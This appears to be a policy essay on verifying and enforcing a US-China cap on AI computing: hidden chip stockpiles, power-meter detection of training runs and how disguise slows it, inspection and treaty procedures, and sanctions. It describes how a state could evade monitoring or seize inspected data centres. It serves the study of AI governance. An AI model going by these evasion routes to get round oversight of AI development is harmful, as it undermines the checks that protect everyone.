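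Another reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the reader's example, an Indian company releases a vaguely described training method that makes its AI subtly smarter. By the time the American regulator raises it with its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. If regulation only halved the recent pace, so that a sixfold gain took two years, 500,000 hidden chips would catch up in about six years.

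Keeping AI research secret might not stop the United States or China from using it in a covert project. One critic of Plan A wants governments to treat advanced AI research like weapons research, with security clearances, penalties for spreading results, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the best methods, and they are the most able to run a covert project. Secrecy would do more to keep discoveries from other countries and private groups.

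### A sudden breakthrough

Steady progress is also only an assumption. The same critic expects that researchers who are allowed to communicate freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. By a common estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of one H100. If someone learned to match the brain's efficiency, 500,000 hidden chips might run about half a million human-level minds. Nobody knows how to do this, and the estimate for the brain is very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that enormous clusters are not physically necessary for human-level AI.

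A defender of Plan A answered that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but MIRI's governance team cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations came from work that used less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Developers still have to test such ideas in larger runs before they can rely on them, which a state with 500,000 chips could do but a group with a few dozen could not. The need for scale therefore protects more against small groups than against the kind of project the AI Futures Project has in mind.

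Astral Codex Ten argues that any deal should achieve its purpose within a few decades, before a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. After that, neither side could verify the deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

### When the cap begins

A hidden project starts with the AI that exists when the cap takes effect, so a later cap leaves it less to develop. The AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after companies have an automated coder, AI that can take over their programming work. Its scenario begins about a year before that point, and the group thinks starting earlier would be safer still.

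As long as AI can't do the research, a hidden project needs scarce human experts. A member of MIRI's team estimates, explicitly as a gut feeling, that progress in frontier algorithms might fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped work. Governments could keep track of 500 people. If AI can do the research, a state needs only a copy of the model and enough chips to run it, so inspectors would learn much less from watching the experts.

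Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it then, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. In its reply to the cheating objection, MIRI likewise assumed that humans were still doing most AI research. A year later, Cotra concluded that AI was already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, so a cap agreed at the end of 2026 would probably start from a worse position than MIRI assumed.

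A further difficulty is that Plan A lets official AI keep improving until it matches the best human experts. One reader asked why a hidden project would still be using weaker AI when dozens of companies had something better. Under Plan A, the models would be guarded against theft. Astral Codex Ten explains that the approved data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model over the network would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices. These measures are also meant to contain the AI. They are less convincing if the thief is the government on whose territory the data centre stands, because auditors from the other side would then have to notice the theft.

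### MIRI's answer to the charge of cheating

Some people object to MIRI's treaty because they think China would sign it and then build superintelligence in secret. MIRI's governance team replies that inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The reply includes a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape, but stresses that nobody knows. Even 10,000 is more than 600 times the largest cluster that MIRI would allow outside registered sites. The number of hidden chips should fall as chips wear out and inspectors keep looking, provided that no new ones leak from the factories.

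MIRI expects states to accept such a treaty only if their leaders believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Leaders who believed that would spend billions on better verification and demand more intrusive inspections if the first ones left doubts. As a last resort, they would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a country that could not show it was complying. A potential cheat would expect this and might never start a hidden project.

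Critics reply that fear of AI does not remove the incentive to cheat, because each country could still gain an advantage by developing AI somewhat beyond what the treaty allows. If both countries thought AI was more dangerous, they argue, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed that too. A defender answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. Fear probably helps more against superintelligence than against smaller violations that look safe and useful, because a frightened leader would not want to build superintelligence.

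MIRI's team also discusses having the treaty's authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a cheat could have. This experiment would replace some of the guesswork about breakout time and how far a hidden project might have got. It might also produce the dangerous AI that the treaty exists to prevent, and the reply's author is undecided about the idea.

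The advantage a hidden project gives a country depends on how advanced everyone else's AI is. One of Plan A's authors argues that 100,000 secret chips would give little advantage under Plan A, because the official AI would be far ahead. The same author argues that those chips might be decisive under a long shutdown, because by 2040 the hidden project could be a few years from automating AI research while the rest of the world had made no progress.

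A reader who prefers dismantling the chip industry disagreed. They argued that in a world with few chips and robots, a secret superintelligence would have to build factories and weapons before it could use its advantage, and others would see them and bomb them. Under Plan A, it could take over an enormous existing stock of chips and robots. The disagreement is about whether a superintelligence could win without much industry behind it. If it could, a hidden project is more dangerous under a shutdown; otherwise, it is more dangerous under Plan A.

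### Why an open violation takes weeks

The estimates of a decade for a hidden project and weeks for an open violation are based on governments having very different numbers of chips. According to Epoch AI, China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it had the same share of the scenario's 200 million chips, it would hold 18 million, or 36 times as many as the hidden project. The gap would widen every year as Plan A added chips to the inspected sites, so an intelligence explosion after an open violation in 2033 might last only about two weeks.

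A government could also combine the two routes. It could use hidden chips for a few years to test banned algorithms and develop better ones, then seize the inspected data centres on its own soil once it was ready to use them. Other states would see the seizure quickly, but by then the government might have done most of the decade's work. States can safely plan around a breakout time of ten years or more only if the violator has no large stock of declared chips to seize.

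## Time lost to detecting, confirming and deciding

Other governments cannot stop a violation until they have noticed a sign of it, confirmed what happened, agreed that it matters and chosen a response. The violator can keep working the whole time. Sensors and inspection schedules largely determine how soon governments notice the first sign. After that, the delay depends mostly on what evidence they will accept and what risks they will take in responding.

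### The first sign

Researchers have studied what monitoring can detect much more than how quickly it would do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) survey the whole range of methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre each method could find. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a single method and is the only one to report detection times in minutes and hours.

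| Method | What it can show | Stated speed or success rate | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns the chips, and how many are missing from a declaration | Owners traced for 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips | Partly in use |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In one test, found every site above 10 megawatts and none of the four below | In use |
| Electricity records | Buildings with a large, constant load | None stated | Needs power companies to cooperate |
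| Power meters at known sites | Whether the chips are training a model | At least 96% of undisguised training, from five minutes of data | Tested only in simulation |
| Devices in or beside the chips | What the chips have been running | Depends on how often inspectors check | Mostly unbuilt |
| Inspections | How many chips are present | Depends on the time between visits | Could begin at once |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, orders and plans | None stated | Could begin with little preparation |

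For most of these methods, governments can choose how quickly they would detect a violation. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking a state's declarations ten times as often would find violations about ten times sooner and cost about ten times as much. If inspectors came every three months, a violation that began on a random date would continue for six weeks on average before the next visit. An open violator with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so about two in three such runs would start and end between visits. Inspectors would learn of those runs only if cameras or chip logs had recorded them. Monthly visits would catch nearly all of these runs in progress, at three times the cost.

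A power meter would be much faster. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at high power and slow down about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that serve customers usually have no such rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to follow the rhythm as it drifts. They set it to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings. Detection took longer when the operator tried to disguise the training. Against the most effective disguise tested, the method found 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. That disguise also nearly doubled the computing power a small test model needed.

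These results come from simulated data centres, and the simulation of customer traffic has not been checked against real measurements. The meter also cannot measure the size of a training run, which matters if a cap permits small ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this problem by deriving an upper limit on the hidden computing consistent with a given power record. According to Kimpson and colleagues, total energy use gives only a weak limit when the operator is trying to cheat.

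Inspectors would learn more from security features inside the chips, or from devices that record the data passing between them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They expected one design, a secure processor attached to existing chips, to take less than two years. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that government and industry build the first fully verifiable data centre. Until such tools exist, Scher and Thiergart would often rely on greater access instead, sending inspectors to count chips and install cameras. A cap on the number of chips depends less on these tools, because inspectors only need to check the declared stock and look for undeclared sites.

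Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take to find an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more that nobody is deliberately hiding. Smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as one layer of evidence to compare with permits and public listings.

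Whistleblowers could provide the earliest warning. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about a secret data centre, including builders, maintenance workers, chip suppliers, accountants and lawyers as well as researchers and officials. Any of them could report the plan before the first chip was switched on, whereas a power meter could detect the data centre only afterwards. But they might all stay silent, and the probability that someone would talk depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

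### Confirming what happened

Most first signs have possible innocent explanations. The power meter responds to any load with the right rhythm, including some large batches of customer work and some programs that have nothing to do with AI. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding up the evidence from many recordings, with a target of one false alarm for every 1,000 honest sites. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 data centres for a day, and one of them is training a model under the most effective disguise:

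expected genuine alarms = 1 × 0.87 = 0.87

expected false alarms = 999 × 0.001 ≈ 1

An alarm would then be correct slightly less than half the time. If a second method with the same accuracy but different causes of error also raised an alarm at that site, the chance of a real violation would be more than 99%. Confirmation is therefore fastest when inspectors already have several kinds of monitoring in place and do not need to negotiate for a second.

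Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could respond to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then concentrate interviews and technical checks on the suspicious site. If doubts remained, they could ask to read the operator's code. In an emergency, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. This would stop a violator from making progress on those chips, though it would not help inspectors finish sooner.

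Arguments about access can take up much of this time, even under a deadline like the Iran deal's 24 days. A permanent body of experts from both sides can settle some doubts without a diplomatic crisis, and the United States and the Soviet Union created one for their 1972 arms agreements. A treaty can also make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, so that inspectors do not have to prove what was happening inside.

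Secrecy causes further delay. To protect a company's models and data, an automatic check might reveal only whether the operator had complied. A more detailed result would be more convincing but could leak valuable information. A government that bases an accusation on evidence from spies has the same problem, because it may have to expose its sources to persuade others.

A state's evidence of a violation may fail to persuade other countries. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*, a study of how states respond to treaty violations, gives examples of American accusations that other countries doubted. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it linked to weapons work. Many allies concluded that American evidence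 was unreliable. Roberts adds that they probably also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Data from a monitoring body run by both sides would be harder to dismiss, but allies could still have a motive to avoid joining in punishment.

### Agreeing that it matters

Governments may accept the facts and still disagree about whether anything dangerous is under way. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A argues that this makes AI much harder to manage than nuclear missiles. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile attack, and each side knows that the other can detect one. The critic argues that nuclear deterrence would be much less effective if the only sign of a launch were a consensus among experts, notorious for disagreeing, that missiles had been launched or might have been. The critic thinks governments face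 this problem with AI.

In Plan A's story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Everyone can see the research. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it. The dispute ends only after the two countries' presidents bargain with, threaten and yell at each other.

The critic's argument is strong against rules that depend on how dangerous a method or model is, but weaker against numerical limits. If a treaty forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and a state trains a model with 10^26, governments can agree that it broke the treaty without agreeing on what the model can do. Expelling inspectors and restarting data centres is almost as clear a signal as a missile launch. Nuclear warnings have not always been clear either. In 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds triggered a false warning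 of American missiles from Soviet satellites.

Even a clear breach can look too small to matter. Cold War officials distinguished "militarily significant" cheating from breaches that showed bad faith without changing the balance of power. Software progress makes this distinction hard to apply to AI, because a training run that is too small to be dangerous one year may be large enough two years later. Governments that wait for a significant violation might therefore not act until a run is already dangerous.

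The more countries an agreement includes, the more their opinions will differ about which violations are significant. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in making North Korea keep its nuclear promises, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq. This problem should be smaller for a compute cap, because an AI that might escape human control would threaten every country. It would be larger if most members thought the violator only wanted a commercial advantage.

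Governments must also decide how much doubt they can accept, and technical experts cannot decide it for them. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides disagreed about procedures and treaty language too, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that most needed inspectors.

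An AI treaty would involve many choices like the one between three inspections and seven. Engineers can set a power meter to raise fewer false alarms if they accept missing more training runs or finding them later. They can calculate this trade-off, but governments have to choose the setting. A government that mainly feared a secret superintelligence would want a sensitive meter, while one with a large AI industry might worry more about interruptions. If they left the choice until after an alarm, the accused state would probably demand near-certainty and the accuser would settle for less. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a related objection to Plan A, arguing that even with good monitoring, the parties would have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes.

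### Deciding what to do

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later led the US arms control agency, thought that negotiators concentrated too much on catching cheats. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), he argued that whether a violator gains depends on the political and military consequences of the violation. A state that expects to be caught may cheat anyway if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, that the risk of detection does not deter cheating by itself.

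Iklé gave several reasons to expect a weak response to a violation. The injured country might value its other policies towards the violator more than punishing something already done. World opinion would have little effect because people forget quickly. International organisations could help keep up the pressure, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses.

Iklé also thought that restoring the pre-treaty military position would not be enough to deter cheating, because a violator would gain if it escaped detection and be no worse off than before the treaty if caught. In his view, the other states had to be visibly ready to go further, accepting higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. With AI, they might be unable to restore even the earlier position, because the violator could keep the models and methods it had developed.

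Uncertainty gives governments another reason to wait. A CSIS commentary argues that law-abiding states are reluctant to accuse even a rival without some proof, and that rivals deliberately create enough confusion to delay accusations. Officials sometimes keep quiet even when they are sure. American leaders concealed some nuclear violations because they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and publicity would encourage other countries to break the rules too.

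Some delays under earlier agreements were very long. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) includes case studies of disputes over a Soviet radar (1983 to 1993), Iraq's weapons (1991 to 2003) and North Korea's nuclear programme (1992 to 2009). Russia Matters notes that the State Department declared Russia in violation of a treaty on medium-range missiles in four annual reports, from 2014 to 2017. The United States did not leave that treaty until 2019. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but Baker and colleagues report that no member has ever done so.

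These examples do not show how long a decision about AI would typically take. They are well known partly because they lasted so long, and governments spent much of that time negotiating or applying pressure, usually thinking they could safely wait. A government that believed a rival was weeks from superintelligence would have a much stronger reason to hurry. But the rival would dispute the evidence, and critics of the Iran deal expected such disputes to take most of a year.

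### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can do some of this arguing in advance. Daley describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all large training runs, and a jointly governed technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow. After an alarm, they would only have to establish whether such a breach had occurred.

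Plan A has no such procedure. The critic who raised the problem of unclear signals also complains that the plan describes how each country could destroy the other's chips but hardly covers how they would settle a dispute before doing so. One of the plan's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include. The author thinks public research and the threat to each side's chips would improve on the present situation even if governments handled every dispute case by case, and invites better proposals. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A as an improvement, but it leaves almost entirely open how long a decision would take.

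A trigger saves time only if it works without a new political decision. Snapback finished on schedule once the European governments started it, but they had waited more than six years to do so. A compute treaty could avoid that delay by making the first response take effect automatically unless governments act to stop it.

An automatic response is dangerous because a false alarm would also trigger it. Friedman warns that because Plan A makes data centres deliberately vulnerable, a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. The harm depends on the response. Suppose that 1,000 monitored sites produce one false alarm a week between them, and that each alarm closes the site for three days. The sites would lose 156 of their 365,000 days of operation in a year, or about 0.04%. Their owners would complain, but the treaty would probably survive. If the same alarms set off military attacks,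 the treaty would collapse within a month.

Weak evidence should therefore trigger only steps that governments can easily reverse, such as an extra inspection or a short pause at one site. A pause could save a lot of time. For example, a violator might be using 100,000 H100s at a declared site when a power meter raises the alarm after one day. If inspectors then took 24 days to get access, as in the Iran deal, and governments debated for 30 days, the time the Security Council had to vote on snapback, the violator would have 55 days, almost twice what it needs for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the alarm led to a pause within another day, the violator would have completed about 7% of the run.

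Triggers have other drawbacks. A state that knows exactly where they are set can stay just below them, much as Iran broke its limits in small steps. Baker and colleagues suggest answering ambiguous violations with partial penalties, or with full penalties some of the time, so that a state cannot safely accumulate such violations. They also want several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment that can shut chips down, because one government could otherwise abuse it. Requiring this approval would bring back some of the delay, unless the parties approved short pauses in advance.

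An automatic pause also depends on the accused state's cooperation if its own staff control the power supply. The state might refuse for an innocent reason, such as hospitals or banks using the data centre. Inspectors could weaken that excuse by having the state name essential services beforehand and arrange for other sites to take them over. If the state still refused, other governments would have a clear breach to respond to, even if they did not yet know what the chips were doing.

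## Diplomatic and economic responses and how fast they work

Once governments decide to respond to a violation, they will usually try diplomacy first and economic pressure second. Diplomacy can work within days if the violator is willing to back down. Economic pressure takes longer, and most forms of it do not affect the chips the violator already has.

### Diplomatic steps

A government could take these steps in order, or skip the early ones if time was short:

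| Step | How soon it could work | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Private demand | Days | An explanation, or a quiet end to the violation |
| Challenge inspection | Days to weeks | Evidence of what is happening at one site |
| Meeting of the treaty body | Days to months | A formal finding and a joint response |
| Publication of evidence | Hours to publish, weeks to have an effect | Support from other countries |
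| Negotiated return to compliance | Weeks to years | Inspectors back on site and forbidden training stopped |

A private demand lets the accused leaders end the violation without public humiliation. They may not have known about it. If a company had started a forbidden training run without telling its government, officials could shut it down within a day or two. But a private demand also warns leaders who are cheating deliberately, and they can use the time to move chips or delete records.

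A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Inspectors could count the chips and read the logs within days of arriving. These inspections are useful when the facts are in doubt, but much less useful in an open violation, when the state may already have expelled the inspectors.

The treaty body could meet within a day, but its decision could take far longer and may never come if the accused state has a veto. A government that gives up on the treaty body can publish its evidence and try to persuade other countries directly. Public accusations are harder for other countries to ignore, but they also make it harder for the violator's leaders to back down.

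The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows how quickly these steps can work under extreme pressure. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October and announced the discovery and a naval blockade on 22 October. Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. Kennedy had also threatened force and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so publicity alone did not bring about the agreement.

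New rules took longer to negotiate. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union had produced nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis, and that the two countries signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban nine months after it. It adds that Chinese leaders have no similar experience to draw from. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 after about nine months of secret talks, and the talks on bringing Iran back into the nuclear deal failed after more than a year.

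With AI, a return to compliance might also be incomplete. The violator could shut down its chips within an hour and readmit inspectors within a day, but it could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a forbidden model.

### What the MIRI draft provides

The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for the first steps. Any member may complain about another, and must tell the treaty's director-general and executive council at the same time. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they suspect that even five may be too long for AI.

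If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can ask the treaty's technical body for more evidence or order a challenge inspection, which requires the accused state to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both sides must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, which could be a problem if intelligence agencies had doubts about 40 of its buildings.

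If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyber and military attacks.

The periods for explanation and access add up to six days. In that time, a state using 100,000 H100s could complete about a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Six days is much better than the 24 days the Iran deal allowed for access alone, but the draft sets no deadline for the council's own decisions.

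The council's voting rule is a more serious weakness. The council approves challenge inspections by consensus, its first members are the United States and China, and the draft does not bar a member from voting on its own case. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

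Protective actions do not need the council's approval. A member with credible evidence may attack first, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. So China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but could not use its veto to make an American attack on it illegal under the treaty. Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. A government that expected a veto would have little reason to wait, especially since the draft lets members skip sanctions in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any open violation. Borrowing the chemical convention's voting rule would give governments more reason to seek a ruling before attacking.

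### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A includes even fewer responses between complaining and destroying chips, so a critic of the AI Futures Project calls it half a deal. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", because the scenario leaves the two presidents to settle a dispute by threatening each other.

The critic mainly argues that an agreement is supposed to narrow the room for bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, should let a small country win a case that it would lose if power decided the outcome. The critic expects governments to refuse Plan A if it lacks such a procedure, because they would be exposing a growing part of their economies to their main rival, which might exploit this for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by provoking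 the destruction of both countries' chips.

One of Plan A's authors argued that even the loose version is better than no deal. The critic replied that the looseness would itself make it harder to get governments to sign.

The critic is right about the gap but too pessimistic about filling it. According to the critic, any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, since neither would let a third country cast the deciding vote. Even without a deciding vote, a procedure could usefully set deadlines for answers, guarantee access to a disputed site and list small penalties that come before large ones. It would still depend on both powers continuing to accept it. The trade system the critic uses as a model has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

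Under Plan A, the two governments jointly control the chip supply. As one such small penalty, they could agree to hold back the accused country's next deliveries until it answers the complaint.

### Stopping new chips

Holding back deliveries works well against a violator with few chips and badly against one with many. Suppose that a state receives 10,000 H100s a month and adds them to its training run as they arrive. With the same chip speed and utilisation as before, stopping the deliveries on the first day would have these effects:

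| H100s at the start | FLOP needed | Time if deliveries continue | Time if they stop | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^26 | 4 months | 8 years | Nearly 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | 3.5 months | 9.5 months | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 28 days | 29 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 10^27 | 7 months | 9.5 months | 2.5 months |

A cutoff delays the state with 100,000 chips by only a day, because few of the new chips would have arrived before its shorter run finished. The delay is longer if the violator needs a long run or a series of runs, because it misses more deliveries.

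The same arithmetic applies to the chips countries sell before any violation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the important question about American sales of H200s, an older Nvidia chip, is whether China gets a few hundred thousand or several million. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than two million chips in a year if exports were unrestricted. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Two million of them could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about two weeks, so stopping further sales at that point would make almost no difference.

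Such chips also stay useful for years. Nvidia now sells a more powerful generation, but AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s. A cutoff might even lead the violator to use its stock more effectively. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will respond to export controls by grouping its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese lab can nearly match the American ones.

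Cutoffs can also be evaded, as chip smuggling into China has shown. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets and calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint. A treaty that tracked every new chip would be harder to evade, but a violator that had prepared for years would probably have arranged other suppliers.

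Cutting off the equipment that makes chips takes longer still to have an effect. Factories can keep running the machines they have, so the shortage appears only as those machines wear out or the factories fail to expand. Withholding maintenance could work somewhat faster. China is developing its own immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns on chips, but they are not ready for production. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that servicing by American and allied firms is speeding up their development, and that existing American export rules already offer a response. Ending that servicing could slow China's chip production over the coming years, but it would have very little effect on a training run that ends next month.

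### Cutting off cloud access

A violator's companies may rent some of their computing power in other countries. ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on advanced American chips in third-country data centres, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. The owners of those data centres could cut off access within hours if their governments told them to. Unlike an export ban, this would take away computing power that the violator was already using.

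Governments can act within days. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday, after the US Commerce Department sent a letter restricting foreign access to the model. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that concern about a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive apparently prompted the letter. The letter concerned access to a finished model, but an order to companies that rent out chips could take effect just as fast if the government had the legal power to issue it.

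How much this would delay the violator depends on how much computing power it rents. If it had 100,000 H100s at home and rented another 50,000 abroad, losing the rented ones at the start would lengthen a run of 10^26 FLOP from 19 days to 29. A state planning a violation would probably move its important work home first. Replacing foreign AI models that its researchers relied on would be harder, unless its own companies had equally good ones.

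### Financial sanctions and wider trade restrictions

Financial sanctions can also begin within days. Governments can freeze a state's foreign assets and bar its banks from international payments. But a data centre that already has its chips needs mainly electricity and staff, and the violator can pay for both in its own currency. Sanctions would affect the training run only if they persuaded the violator's leaders to stop it. Western governments froze about half of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia was still fighting three years later.

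A wider trade embargo would damage the violator's economy more, but it would also give the violator and its customers a reason to evade it. A guest on Statecraft describes how a "ghost fleet" outside American jurisdiction came to carry Venezuelan and Iranian oil to China, until sanctions on ships no longer stopped the flow. President Trump could have pressed China to buy less, but the guest says he was unwilling to wreck a trade deal with it and chose to seize ships instead.

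The same trade deal seems to have softened the US response to Chinese hacking, which is how Iklé had expected governments to behave. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes concern about damaging the deal and notes that the administration had not yet responded proportionately to what many lawmakers call one of the most sweeping espionage campaigns ever to target the United States.

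The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | How soon it could start | When it would slow the violator | Effect on chips already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chip deliveries | Days | Months or years if the stock is large | None |
| Stop equipment and servicing | Days to weeks | Probably years | None |
| Cut off rented chips | Hours to days | At once | Removes those held abroad |
| Financial sanctions | Days | Only if leaders give in | None directly |
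| General trade embargo | Days to months | Only if leaders give in | Almost none; spare parts run short |

All of these responses could still deter a violation. Leaders who expected an embargo might decide that breaking the cap was not worth it. But the embargo would have to be large enough to frighten them and the threat believable enough for them to expect it, and both depend on how much harm from the embargo the other countries could bear themselves.

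### Throttling and China's ability to retaliate

Salib (2026) proposes using economic pressure to secure a deal on AI development, before there is one to enforce. The essay, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein for the legal website Lawfare, responds to calls from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow AI development. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", seems to describe an exchange in which Washington gives up throttling and Beijing agrees to slow down.

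The United States could threaten to restrict only what AI needs, such as chips, equipment and cloud access, or it could threaten ordinary trade as well. The narrower threat has some force because China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Perry World House considers China's chip shortage the most significant threat to that goal. A threat to prolong the shortage puts years of Chinese progress at risk, so it does not need to work within weeks.

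However, the threat would weaken once a deal was in force. If the United States relaxed its controls in return for pacing, China would accumulate chips, and each month of deliveries would reduce the delay that a later cutoff could cause. One strategy discussed in Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* is to sell China chips in the hope of making it more dependent on American technology. Dependence would make a cutoff more painful in the long run, but during a violation China could still use the chips it had already received.

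China could also retaliate with export restrictions. According to Just Security, it has used them for political purposes since 2010, when it limited sales to Japan of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts, during a dispute. China passed a new export control law in 2020 and imposed controls on critical minerals in late 2024. It supplies most of the minerals that go into chips, clean energy technology and many defence products. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the mineral bans and concluded that China had chosen niche metals to hurt strategic American industries, and that each new round would probably be more damaging and harder to offset.

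The trade conflict of 2025 gives some idea of how fast economic retaliation can work. In early April, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths. Deliveries slowed, and some European firms had to halt production, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025). The institute suggests that this may have been a deliberate warning to Europe not to join in American trade measures. On 12 May, less than six weeks after China introduced the licences, the United States and China announced a temporary truce. The institute thinks retaliating may have given China more leverage than holding back would have. American businesses also disliked the tariffs, so the rare earth restrictions were probably not the only reason for the truce.

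On 30 October 2025, the two presidents agreed to a second truce, which suspended parts of the conflict for a year (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025, *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*). China has used the time to prepare. Inside Retail's *Inside China’s expanding economic toolkit targeting the US* lists tighter rare-earth licensing, laws to punish foreign firms that move their supply chains out of China, and a ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres. The ban also makes China less vulnerable to a chip cutoff.

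This record suggests that throttling would be a poor response to a violation in progress. If China had a large stock of chips, a cutoff would take months to slow its AI work, while factories in America and Europe might run short of rare earths within weeks. The United States and its allies would be under pressure to settle first. Extending the threat to all trade would hurt both China and everyone else sooner.

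Throttling is more likely to work as Salib and Goldstein propose using it, as a bargaining threat while China is still short of chips. Even then, China has to believe that Washington would carry out the threat. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group says the United States is choosing between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, but considers a middle path more likely than either.

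China would face the same problem if the United States were the violator. It could withhold minerals to slow the production of new chips, but the United States already has the world's largest stock of chips.

### Kuwait in 1990 and Iran from 2005

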